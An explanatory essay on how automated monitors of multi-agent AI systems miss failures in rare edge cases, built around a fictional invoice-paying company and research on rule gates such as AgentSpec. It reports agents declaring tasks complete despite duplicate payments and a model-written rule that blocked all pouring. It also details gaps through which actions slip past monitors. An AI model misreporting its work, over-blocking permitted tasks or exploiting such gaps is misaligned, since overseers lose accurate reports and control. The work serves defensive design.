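# How reliable automated supervision of multi-agent AI systems is in rare edge cases

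## What are automated supervision and rare edge cases?

Automated supervision uses software instead of people to watch what an AI system does and to stop or report what goes wrong. It matters most where AI systems take actions as well as answer questions, such as sending messages, changing records and moving money, often faster than anyone could check each step. An edge case is a condition, usually rare in use, that is at or beyond the limits of what a system's designers and testers had in mind. Both subjects bear on the claim that a system of several AI agents with no human oversight is only as trustworthy as its least-tested edge case.

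An edge case does harm only when it occurs, the system then fails, and the supervising software misses the failure. Each of these has its own frequency. An edge case therefore differs from the weakest link in the proverb about a chain, because every link carries the load all the time.

### Agents and their monitors

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as calling a tool or messaging another agent, over several steps. Ordinary software carries out these actions, returns the results to the model and keeps a memory of earlier steps, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. A multi-agent system is several agents that divide a task and pass results to one another. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, partly because an agent typically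 accepts another agent's wrong figure and builds on it.

They name invoice processing among the uses of agents. In a constructed example, a company pays its suppliers through four agents. A reader agent extracts the supplier, the amount and the bank details from each invoice, and a matching agent compares them with the company's orders. Two paying agents then send a total of 10,000 payments a month. Three rules apply. No payment may exceed €15,000, no paying agent may send one supplier more than €20,000 a day, and payments to unknown suppliers go to a person. Nobody looks at the other payments. The company and all figures given for it are fictional.

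A monitor is software that watches agents' actions or outputs and raises an alarm, blocks an action or passes it to a person. A rule-based monitor applies the company's rules as fixed, explicit conditions. A model-based monitor uses a language model or a trained classifier to judge behaviour. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether the agent in each test task had broken any of a list of constraints, such as a ban on exposing personal data. Such a judge can cover conduct that nobody knows how to write as a fixed rule, but it also has faults that fixed rules don't. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists biases towards answers in a certain position, longer answers and the judging model's own output.

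Monitors also differ in when they act. Gates decide whether to allow an action before it takes effect, while other monitors examine what has already happened. This timing matters a lot for payments, because a company that learns of a wrong transfer the next morning has to ask for its money back. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a study of rule-based gates for agents that use tools, reports that a gate blocks a known forbidden step on every run in which the rule applies. This does not extend to forbidden steps that nobody has identified in advance.

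The arrangement is older than language models. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018), a specialist in self-driving car safety, paired a "doer", which does the normal work and doesn't need to be trusted, with a simple "checker", which alone must keep the system safe. Engineers must therefore build the checker to the stricter standard. Likewise, the less the company trusts its agents with payments, the more it relies on the three rules.

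A monitor's miss rate is the share of real failures it does not flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of acceptable behaviour it flags. Designers can usually lower one rate by letting the other rise. A gate that blocked every payment would miss no failures but would be useless. Even a false alarm rate of 1% would hold up about 100 good payments a month.

The miss rate is harder to measure, because someone has to establish by other means which failures occurred. Testers call that means an oracle, and Zhao strictly distinguishes the failure from the oracle's judgement of it, since an oracle can also miss failures or flag acceptable outcomes as failures. For the company, the oracle might be an auditor who compares payments with deliveries. Without one, a month with no alarms could mean that no payments were wrong or that the rules missed every wrong payment. The policy violations in *Reason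 Less, Verify More* likewise produced no tool errors to show which runs had gone wrong.

### Failure probability and the operational profile

In Zhao's vocabulary, a system fails when it does not provide the required service under the specified conditions. For the company, this means paying the wrong amount, paying the wrong recipient, or paying money it did not owe. The failure probability is the chance of a failure on one task drawn from a stated kind of case or from the whole mix of use. Here, a task is one invoice, from arrival to payment. A kind of case is a group of tasks similar enough that tests on some are evidence about the others. The operational profile gives the share of real use that falls into each kind. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes the operational profile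 from software engineering, where it is a probability distribution over the inputs a program receives in operation.

The overall failure probability is a weighted sum. If a share *p*₁ of the tasks is of one kind, with failure probability *θ*₁, a share *p*₂ of another kind, with *θ*₂, and so on, then

*θ* = *p*₁*θ*₁ + *p*₂*θ*₂ + …

An experiment in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the weights matter. It tested three models as the reading agent in a pipeline that returns the hazard statements listed by the European Chemicals Agency for a substance. The smallest model made no error in 20 runs on substances with one statement, but failed in 30 of 70 runs on substances with two or more. At these rates, it would fail on about 34% of requests if 80% of them concerned substances with two or more statements, and on about 9% if only 20% did.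 Nine substances, run ten times each, are little evidence for rating any model, but the dependence on the profile follows from the arithmetic.

Such probabilities are easiest to estimate from tests when every task is an independent draw. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to models that start each task in a fresh session, and note that agents linked through memory or tool use violate this independence assumption. For example, an agent that makes payments violates it if its next step depends on what it has already sent that day.

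### Three ways of being rare

There is no settled definition of an edge case. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, found no unified definition in their field. The British standards body, BSI, uses the term for a single rare but plausible value of one parameter (*Edge case*, 2022) and calls rare combinations of values corner cases (*Corner case*, 2020). Rahmani and colleagues survey both together because the literature often uses the words interchangeably. Neither definition covers a third kind of rare case, in which a language model sometimes produces an unusual output from an ordinary input. The term should include all three, since each can be something designers and testers did not anticipate.

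The simplest kind of edge case is an unusual input, such as a handwritten invoice or one in a currency the company has never dealt in. These inputs need not be extreme. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman imagines a car whose training data come from dry days and wet days. The data lack frozen roads, which are far from both groups, but they also lack roads still damp after the rain has stopped, which fall between them. The company's equivalent would be a document that bills for one delivery and credits another, when the designers had planned only for separate bills and credit notes.

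A language model can produce an unlikely output from an ordinary input because it generates text partly by random sampling. It can read the same clear invoice correctly a thousand times and then give a wrong amount the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found many queries for which the probability that a sampled output shows a given behaviour is below 1% but not zero. Over *n* independent tasks, each with probability *p*, the chance of at least one such output is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the reader agent misplaces the decimal point on one clear invoice in 10,000, a tester who runs 100 clear invoices has about a 1% chance of seeing the error. The company, which makes 10,000 payments a month, has a 63% chance of at least one such error each month.

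Several experiments confirm that identical conditions produce different outcomes, but too often to count as rare. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) had 12 models attempt each of 73 aircraft emergency tasks three times in a simulated cockpit. In 268 of the 876 pairs of model and task (30.6%), the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The models often skipped steps they were able to do. For 10 of the 12, more than half of the required steps they left out in a failed run were ones they carried out in another run of the same task. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) attributes such mixed results to random sampling at each decision point, because the model and the difficulty of the task stay the same. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, a low-cost model succeeded on 29.6% of single attempts at airline tasks, but it succeeded in all five attempts on only 8.0% of tasks.

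These tasks are difficult, and the figures do not carry over to a well-built payment system, where the problem is that a small probability of error barely affects the averages. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is its success rate over repeated runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent with a success rate of 99.9% scores 0.996, but at 10,000 payments a month it still gets about ten wrong.

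Finally, an unusual combination can consist entirely of ordinary events. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, give the example of an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Designers expect each of these conditions, but the four rarely occur together. Koopman and colleagues would call the combination an edge case only if it had a new effect that the system could not handle without special design work. At the company, a supplier occasionally sends the same invoice twice by mistake, and the two paying agents work side by side all day. If the two copies reach different paying agents within the same minute, before either payment appears in the records, the company may pay twice. If the amounts are moderate, this would not break any of the three rules.

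### Rare is not the same as untested

A case that is rare in use can still be tested often. Payments above €15,000 may come up twice a month at the company, but testers can run a thousand made-up ones through the gate in an afternoon. Koopman, Kane and Black account for this in their definition, under which a rare situation is no longer an edge case once engineers have identified and handled it. They also treat "rare" as relative to the scale of use, and mean situations that will come up often enough in a full fleet to be a problem.

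The opposite combination, a case that is common in use but missing from the tests, is easier to overlook. Koopman argues that a situation counts as an edge case for a self-driving car if the training data under-represent it, however common it is on the road. His team found that an early vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. The same thing happens with tests. If the company's testers took their sample from last year's suppliers, and a new supplier who prints the total at the top of the page now sends 600 invoices a month, then 6% of all payments are of a kind that nobody has tested.

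A single successful trial does not show that a system handles a case reliably either. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent may pass a test in one run and fail it in the next, although nothing in the system has changed. "Least-tested" is therefore a matter of degree that depends on how many runs a kind of case has had, and statistics are needed to determine what a given number of runs without failure proves.

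### When harm goes uncaught

Harm goes uncaught when the system fails and the monitor misses the failure. For a given kind of case, the probability of this on a single task is the probability of failure multiplied by the monitor's miss rate on failures in that kind of case. This holds even if the agents and the monitor tend to err on the same tasks, because the miss rate covers only tasks where the system failed. The calculation is unreliable if the miss rate comes from other failures.

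Suppose 100 of the company's monthly invoices correct earlier ones, and the agents sometimes pay the full corrected amount on top of the first payment. The rules flag few of these errors because the supplier is known and the amount is normal. Errors on ordinary invoices are typically garbled names or inflated amounts, and the rules flag most of those.

| Kind of case | Payments a month | Failure probability | Failures a month | Miss rate | Uncaught failures a month |
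|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice | 9,900 | 0.1% | 9.9 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Corrected invoice | 100 | 10% | 10.0 | 90% | 9.0 |

About four fifths of the uncaught failures come from 1% of the payments. A manager who measured the miss rate only on ordinary invoices, and applied that 20% rate to all 19.9 failures, would expect four uncaught failures a month instead of eleven.

The example favours the claim so far, but this result depends on the profile. If only one corrected invoice arrived each month, with the same failure probability and miss rate, corrected invoices would cause about one uncaught failure a year, while ordinary invoices would still cause two a month. The least-tested case would then contribute very little to the total.

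A count of failures also doesn't measure their severity. At the company, a duplicate payment of €40 and one of €14,000 each count as one uncaught failure. Rabanser and colleagues define risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. They exclude it from their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

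## How does an unforeseen case get past a rule-based monitor?

A rule-based monitor misses a failure that its written conditions don't cover, even if its software works perfectly. These gaps are easiest to find in a language made for such rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced one in which each rule has a trigger (an event), a check (one or more conditions) and an enforcement (a response).

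### One rule in three parts

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son and a regular recipient. The agent might one day pick a different Bob, so a rule checks before every transfer whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, prompts the user to confirm.

In the same syntax, the payment company's daily limit might look like this:

```
rule @daily_supplier_limit
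trigger
  Pay
check
  agent_total_to_supplier_above(20000)
enforce
  stop
end
```

`Pay` is the tool the paying agents use to send money. The condition is the name of a short function in ordinary program code that adds the proposed payment to what this agent has already sent this supplier today, and returns "true" if the total is above €20,000. The response `stop` ends the agent's task. A rule's response can also be to ask a person, prompt the language model to reconsider, or run a fixed action.

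AgentSpec evaluates its rules before an action, after the result of an action comes back, and when the agent finishes. It intervenes only if the event named in a rule occurs and all of that rule's conditions are true. Otherwise, the agent carries on.

### Where each part can leave a gap

The trigger covers only the events that someone listed. If the company later adds a tool for batch payments and nobody adds it to the rule, those payments can go out without any limit. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes this problem for ordinary programs. A rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, including those deep in the system. Agents that write and run their own code make the list harder to complete, because a script that sends forty payments may reach the monitor as a single action. *Runtime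 Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes running such code in a sandbox that presents each system call as a separate step, but describes connecting the sandbox to the rules as an open engineering problem.

Conditions can also fail in other ways, often because they were written for the form the case had taken before. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules, one rule meant to protect critical configuration files recognised only the files and directories mentioned in its examples and missed similar ones. At the company, the familiar form is an amount in euros with a decimal point. A function that expects this form reads the German-style amount "18.000" as eighteen euros and lets the payment through under the €15,000 limit, while the bank reads it as eighteen thousand. A payment of 14,000 British pounds also passes if the function compares only the numbers. And if the records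 list one supplier as both "Müller" and "Mueller", each spelling gets its own daily total.

Small conversion errors are harder to notice. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives the example of three agents that record the length of the same beam in metres, millimetres and inches. If one of them converts millimetres to inches by dividing by 25 instead of 25.4, a 1-metre beam comes back as 1.016 metres. A check for plausible lengths would accept that value.

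A daily limit also needs a definition of "day". Two payments of €12,000, at 23:58 and 00:03, fall on different dates, so they are checked separately and each is below the limit, even though the supplier receives €24,000 within five minutes. A limit on the past 24 hours, like the example team budget in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), would count both payments together.

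The same rule has another gap, because it totals what each agent pays, while the company cares about what each supplier receives. In AgentSpec, rules about a single action are easy to write, but rules about a long history are harder. When *VIGIL* (2026) compared several monitors on the same policies, it could only approximate in AgentSpec the policies that depend on events far back in the record.

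Some conditions have no fixed test. A rule against emailing personal data can search for anything shaped like a phone number or an account number, but it will miss the personal data in "our bookkeeper is having her operation on Monday". *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses "contains personal data" as its example of a condition that only a fallible judge can evaluate.

The response can fail too. Suppose the function has to look up the day's total in a database. The programmer has to choose what the function returns if the database does not respond in time. If it returns "false", AgentSpec allows the payment, so the limit stops working when the database is overloaded, which may well be when an unusual number of payments is going out. Asking a person works only if someone answers, and a system without human oversight needs a default instead. Even `stop` can do damage if it interrupts a task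 after an agent has marked an invoice as paid but before the money has gone out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safe behaviour, warns that blocking unsafe actions does not by itself make the whole task end safely.

### Two agents pay the same invoice

The company can pay an invoice twice even if the supplier sends it only once. Suppose a known supplier bills the company for €12,000 on a morning when the bank's system is slow. The gate counts a payment towards an agent's total as soon as it allows the payment.

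| Time | What happens | Total that the rule compares with €20,000 | Money sent to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The first paying agent submits €12,000, and the gate allows it. | €12,000 (first agent) | €12,000 |
| 10:00:30 | The bank has not answered. The agent reports a timeout, and the invoice goes back into the queue as unpaid. | €12,000 (first agent) | €12,000 |
| 10:01:00 | The second paying agent takes the invoice, finds no payment in the bank's records and submits €12,000. The gate allows it. | €12,000 (second agent) | €24,000 |
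| 10:01:30 | The bank carries out both requests. | No further check | €24,000 |

Each payment is below €15,000, each agent's total is below €20,000, and the supplier is known. The limit fails only because the retry went to a different agent. If the first agent had tried again itself, its total would have reached €24,000 and the rule would have stopped it.

The second agent sensibly checked before paying. Li (2026) measured how much such checks help in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. He had nine models carry out tasks such as billing customers and sending emails in simulated services, and introduced faults across 25,930 runs. In some runs, the service had carried out a request but its confirmation was lost. The strongest models, when told to do everything exactly once, checked first and produced a duplicate in only 0.5% of these runs. When the request was still on its way, the check found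 nothing, and the same models produced duplicates in 56% of runs. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of all runs with a duplicate, so a monitor that relied on their reports would have missed most of them. Li tested one agent at a time and caused the faults himself, so his figures don't show how often two agents would duplicate a payment in normal use.

He also proved that more careful checking cannot solve the problem. An agent has to resend a lost request to finish the task. It cannot tell a late request from a lost one when it decides to resend, so it will resend a late request too. Waiting helps only if there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive.

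Heng proves a more general version. A decision-maker can be sure of acting correctly only if some single action is correct in every situation that fits the available information. Using a better model, or more agents that discuss the same information, does not change this. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) applies similar reasoning to monitors. If each action passes its own agent's check but the actions together break a rule, a check that uses only one agent's information cannot reliably detect the violation. At 10:01, the second agent's limit uses the same data whether the first payment has failed or is about to arrive.

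A shared counter for each supplier would have stopped the second payment, because the second €12,000 would have brought the total to €24,000. But the counter has to rise when the gate allows a payment. If it rose only when the bank confirmed one, it would still be at zero at 10:01. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, therefore reserve the money before a request goes out. The gate must also check the counter and raise it in one indivisible step. Otherwise, as *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* warns, the total can change between the check and the payment, and two agents that check at the same moment can both pass.

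Telling the agents the running total may not keep them within a shared limit. In one of Heng's experiments, teams of three agents shared a limit of 20 command runs. They exceeded it in all five trials when they couldn't see the current count, and in four of five when they could. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st run, no team exceeded the limit. Five trials per version are very few, but the last result was guaranteed by the software's design.

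The problem grows when many agents react to the same event. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes fifty purchasing agents that may each order up to $50,000 of goods for a business that can tolerate $250,000 of exposure a day. An alert about rising prices gives all of them a good reason to buy at once. With separate checks on each purchase, the agents overdrew the limit by a factor of 2.4, while a single shared ledger kept their total within it.

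Even a shared counter catches the duplicate invoice only because €24,000 is above the limit. Two payments of €9,000 for the same invoice would pass. To catch those, the company needs a rule about invoices, such as requiring an idempotency key, a label that lets the bank carry out a request only once, however often it arrives. Resending the request with the same key is then correct whether the first one was lost or late, as Heng's theorem requires. When Li let every service accept such keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second. The company would have to derive the key from the invoice, because two paying agents that each made up their own key would produce different ones.

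### Allow by default or deny by default

A shared limit would also wrongly block the second of two genuine €12,000 invoices from the same supplier. Every rule must either allow or block unforeseen cases, and either choice causes some errors.

AgentSpec allows actions by default, since it does nothing unless a rule applies. But a rule can be worded to deny by default. One of its rules stops a household robot from pouring a liquid unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The rule therefore blocks pouring on a laptop, or on any object its writers never considered. This rule alone prevented 96 hazardous scenarios in the paper's tests. A list of things that must stay dry would have let the robot pour on anything missing from it. The company's rule about unknown suppliers also denies by default, while its two limits on amounts allow by default.

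Which default is cheaper depends on the unforeseen cases. Let *q* be the share of them that are harmful, *L* the loss from allowing a harmful one and *D* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Denying by default costs less if

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*D*.

Suppose that 200 of the company's monthly payments are of kinds no rule mentions, and that 2% of these are wrong, by €6,000 on average. Allowing them all loses €24,000 a month. Blocking them all delays 196 correct payments, which costs €5,880 at €30 per delay. If the average error were €1,000, allowing them all would lose only €4,000 and would be the cheaper choice. But nobody knows *q*, the share of payments that are wrong, for unforeseen cases. The cost of delay also stays this low only if someone eventually reviews the blocked payments.

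Experiments give some idea of how much blocking interferes with useful work. With AgentSpec's hand-written rules, the household robot's success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The o1 model did worse when given a vague instruction not to pour liquids where this would be unsafe, writing a rule that banned all pouring, including watering plants. Ray tested gates in which a language model judged each action. One blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and its task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. Another blocked 12%, and success fell only to 24.3%. These gates did not work from fixed lists, so the figures illustrate the effect of heavy blocking in general.

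Denying by default works best against unusual inputs, such as a new currency or an unknown document type. It would not have stopped the duplicate payment, because the supplier, the amount and the tool were all permitted. It also has no effect on actions that don't trigger a check.

### What tests on known hazards show

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written AgentSpec rules in three settings. For agents that write and run code, they used a collection of test cases covering 25 kinds of risk, with 30 cases for each, and based the rules on the collection's descriptions of those risks. The rules stopped over 90% of unsafe executions. For a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task in all ten categories. For self-driving software, the rules kept the car within the law in all eight scenarios.

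The rules covered the code agent's programs unevenly. In two categories no rule applied, and inspection showed that the programs did not contain the flaw in question. In the other categories, the agent tried to run 364 programs and the rules flagged 333 (91%). The 31 that passed included 22 of the 25 programs in one category, side channels, in which a program gives away information indirectly, for example through how long it takes to run. If those 22 did contain the flaw, the miss rate was 88% in this category and about 3% in the rest. People who inspected the flagged programs judged 58 harmless and let them run, so there were also many false alarms.

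The o1 model then wrote rules from a few sample rules and, for code and household tasks, a tenth of the test cases. Its rules stopped 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining cases. For the household robot, Wang and colleagues report that 95.56% of the cases the rules flagged were unsafe (precision) and that the rules flagged 70.96% of the unsafe cases (recall), a miss rate of about 29%. But the paper also gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases in which the rules intervened, which would mean a miss rate of about 4%. These figures conflict, so neither miss rate is a safe estimate. In the driving test, where o1 had no example cases, its rules prevented law-breaking in five of eight scenarios. One of the failures involved a speed limit for fog and rain that applied only in the fast lane.

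All of these tests used hazards that the rule writers, human or model, already had descriptions or examples of. In o1's test, the code and household cases were new to it but came from familiar categories. *AIR* (2026), which tested rules written by a later OpenAI model on the same code collection, notes that cases within a category are very similar, so one rule often covers a whole category. A different kind of risk usually needs another rule. Good results on 25 categories are therefore weak evidence that a monitor will catch cases from a new one. A better test would withhold entire categories from the rule writers. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) comes close to this, and found that AgentSpec rules written for one set of tools caught almost nothing on another.

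Measured miss rates can change even when new cases come from the same collections. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, recorded new runs of code agents and household robots, labelled them as safe or unsafe, and applied expert-written AgentSpec rules to them. On code, the rules missed only 1 of 38 unsafe runs but raised 31 false alarms. On household tasks, they raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs, or 67%. Wang and colleagues had found no remaining hazards on tasks from the same collection. The two studies used different models and labelled hazards differently, so one does not refute the other. Ma and colleagues were also presenting a method for improving such rules, and a weak starting point makes the improvement look larger. Still, the gap suggests that a miss rate of zero can depend heavily on who drew up the list of hazards.

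One method revises its rules automatically whenever they disagree with the labels on past runs. After revision, the rules missed none of the 38 unsafe code runs and 3 of the 52 unsafe household runs. The household result is probably too favourable. The whole household collection contains only 52 unsafe runs, so the test apparently included some that the method had learned from. The method also depends on someone noticing and labelling a failure first. If a company pays an invoice twice and nobody notices, the failure is not labelled and the rule stays the same.

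### What no gate can enforce

A complete list of hazards would still leave some requirements that no gate can enforce. Ray's theorem identifies which ones, for gates that never block or change an action in a compliant history. For such a gate to enforce a policy, every violation must show at a definite step, so that there is an action to block. The gate must also be able to determine, from its memory and the facts it receives, whether the history so far is acceptable. If both conditions hold, the gate can enforce the policy by tracking the history and blocking any action that would make it unacceptable.

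The requirement that every payment is eventually confirmed fails the first condition. Suppose the company pays on Monday and has no confirmation by Tuesday. The requirement has not been violated yet, because the confirmation may come on Wednesday. The same is true on every later day, so the violation can't be detected at any particular step. The gate could refuse the payment on Monday, but then it would also refuse payments that suppliers would have confirmed. Holding the payment until the confirmation arrives wouldn't work either, because a supplier confirms only money it has received. Once a payment has gone out, the gate cannot take it back.

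The theorem builds on Schneider's work. He showed that monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it before it breaks a policy can enforce only "safety properties", which require that some bad thing never happens. In one of his examples, a customer has already paid a seller. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything else before delivering, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller may do nothing. A delivery due within 30 days becomes late at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot prevent this either, because it can stop a program but not the passage of time. It can enforce a deadline counted in the program's own steps, because it can refuse the next step.

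The company can use this to replace the requirement with one that a gate can enforce, such as refusing any new payment to a supplier while an earlier one is unconfirmed. The gate could then detect a violation at a definite step, the next payment. If the rule covered both paying agents, it would have stopped the second €12,000 payment at 10:01, and it would also stop a duplicate payment of €9,000. However, suppliers who send several invoices a day would have to wait for each payment to be confirmed before receiving the next.

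Ray's second condition explains why the type of counter matters. To enforce a daily limit per recipient, his gate keeps a counter for each recipient and day, and takes the date from a trusted clock. Without the combined total, the company's gate cannot detect that a supplier has already received too much. The ban on sending personal data meets the first condition, because a violation is visible when the email goes out. But the theorem assumes that the question "does this contain personal data?" is answered correctly. If a language model answers it, the guarantee holds only when the model is right.

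Software can find some faults in rules before anyone uses them, but Ray shows that this checking has limits too. If rules may use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can decide in every case whether the rules could ever block anything. A program can decide this for a restricted class of rules that includes daily limits per recipient. In that class, the conditions must also cover every possible input, and any case the author leaves out counts as a violation.

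Neither result shows whether a rule expresses what its author meant. The per-agent limit meets both of Ray's conditions, and the gate enforced it without error while the supplier received €24,000. Schneider treats turning an informal requirement into a formal rule as a familiar software engineering problem. He recommends working out what the rule implies and trying it in various scenarios, but this would have exposed the gap only if someone had thought of a scenario with two paying agents and a slow bank.

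## Why do systems of several agents have more untested cases?

The duplicate payment on the morning when the bank was slow required two agents, so a tester who tried each paying agent alone would have missed it. Each added agent brings new combinations of actions and new orders in which they can happen, so the number of possible cases grows much faster than the number of agents.

### Counting combinations and orders

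If three agents act at the same time and each chooses one of five tools, a single step allows 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 joint choices. Testing each agent's tools separately takes only 15 tests. Over four steps, there are 125⁴ possible sequences, or about 244 million. At one test per second, trying each sequence once would take almost eight years.

Timing adds to this even if the agents always do the same things. If three agents each send four messages in a fixed order, the twelve messages can interleave in

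12! / (4! × 4! × 4!) = 34,650

different orders. A fourth such agent would raise the number to about 63 million.

Testing takes less work than these counts suggest, because many orders lead to the same result. If two messages go to different agents and affect none of the same data, it doesn't matter which goes first. If only one of each agent's four messages affects the other agents, because it changes a shared record, then only the order of those three messages matters, one from each of the three agents, and the number of orders to test falls from 34,650 to six.

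Such grouping can greatly reduce the number of tests the payment company needs. Suppose again that two copies of an invoice reach different paying agents, and that each agent checks the records, pays, and marks the invoice as paid. These six actions can interleave in 20 orders. In two of them, one agent finishes before the other starts, so the later agent sees that the invoice is already paid. In the other 18, both agents check the records before either has marked the invoice, and the company pays twice. Two tests are enough to cover all 20 orders, one with the agents working in turn and one with their work overlapping. But a tester who submits invoices one at a time sees only the two harmless orders. These are also by far the most common in daily use, because two copies rarely arrive within the same minute. The number of possible orders is therefore a poor guide to how many tests the company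 needs or how often it will pay twice.

Grouping works only if testers know which steps affect each other. In ordinary software, they can often tell this from the data each step reads and writes. This is harder with language models because every message an agent reads becomes part of the text it uses to generate its next action. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that results depended on the order in which agents spoke, and that larger models were no less sensitive to that order. Two orders that look equivalent to a programmer may therefore lead to different actions.

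The counts also omit many details that could cause a failure. For example, "the agent chose the payment tool" is a single case, whatever the amount, supplier or wording of the invoice.

### How a wrong result travels

Suppose the reader agent reads €1,450 as €14,500. The result is well-formed, since it is a number in the right field and below the €15,000 limit, so no rule stops it. What happens next depends on what the other agents do with it.

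The matching agent may compare the amount with the order, notice the difference and have the invoice read again. If the order has no fixed price, as with electricity, it may accept the amount and pass it on. It may instead alter the error. If it treats €14,500 as an annual total and divides by twelve, the company pays €1,208.33, a figure that no longer looks like the result of a misplaced decimal point. The error can also stay masked if the paying agents take the amount from the order instead of the invoice. The misreading then does no harm until someone changes that step. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a case in which the first agent is right and a later agent replaces its correct answer with a wrong one.

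Reid and colleagues illustrate the damage with a hypothetical example from manufacturing. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". A procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units at express prices, a planning agent books overtime, and a logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses. Each of the last three agents would pass if tested alone, because its output is right for the input it received. A tester could still find the weakness in a single agent by giving it an absurd forecast and seeing whether it objects, but only if the tester thought to try one.

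Similarly, in an experiment described in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

How far an error spreads depends partly on how many agents receive it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) put factual errors into the inputs of six kinds of multi-agent system that answered questions from Wikipedia articles. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent received the error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. The systems were not very accurate to begin with, and one fell from 38% of questions correct to 8% when all its agents received the errors. Still, the difference suggests that the company should worry more about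 a wrong entry in a supplier register that all its agents use than about an error that only one of them sees.

The arrangement of the agents also affects how much errors grow. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. By their measure, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and nobody checked their results, but only by a factor of 4.4 when a central agent checked them first. The factor of 17.2 does not mean that independent agents fail at 17 times as many tasks. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if *n* agents each do a subtask with the same chance of error, and any error spoils the result, the whole task is at most *n* times as likely to fail as one subtask, so five agents could at most quintuple the failure probability.

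Measurements of how errors spread between agents can also be wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and one of them had the wrong destination. When another agent reported the mistake, the automatic judge could count the report as a new error because it mentioned the wrong destination, so a team that was catching errors could appear to be spreading them.

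### Twenty steps at 95%

People often estimate the reliability of a task by multiplying the success rates of its steps. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This estimate assumes that failures are independent and that nothing corrects them.

Independence matters because failures that cluster affect fewer runs. If 5% of steps fail in 100 runs of 20 steps each, there are 100 failures. These affect about 64 runs if they fall at random, but only ten if each affected run has ten of them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found this kind of clustering for two models in a simulated household. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the success rates for single steps always underestimated the share of runs without an error.

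Some results in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which tested ten models in 23,392 runs, seem to point the opposite way. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where the calculation predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%. The paper attributes such gaps to agents persisting in their errors. That explanation is incomplete, because if one uncorrected error is enough to fail a task, further errors cannot make the outcome worse. The chance of a first error per step must also have been higher in the longer tasks, perhaps because those tasks were harder or the growing text made the model less accurate. Across all ten models, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, which is still above the roughly 34% that the same formula gives for that average.

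*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the share of correct steps in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Agents rarely recovered from an error, so earlier mistakes probably caused some of this decline. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to fail completely. The 36% is therefore a reference point, and the true figure could be well above or below it.

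Correction changes the result even more. If the system corrects a share *c* of the failed steps before they do harm, the success probability becomes

(1 − 0.05 × (1 − *c*))²⁰.

Correcting half of the failures raises it from 36% to 60%, and correcting nine in ten raises it to 90%.

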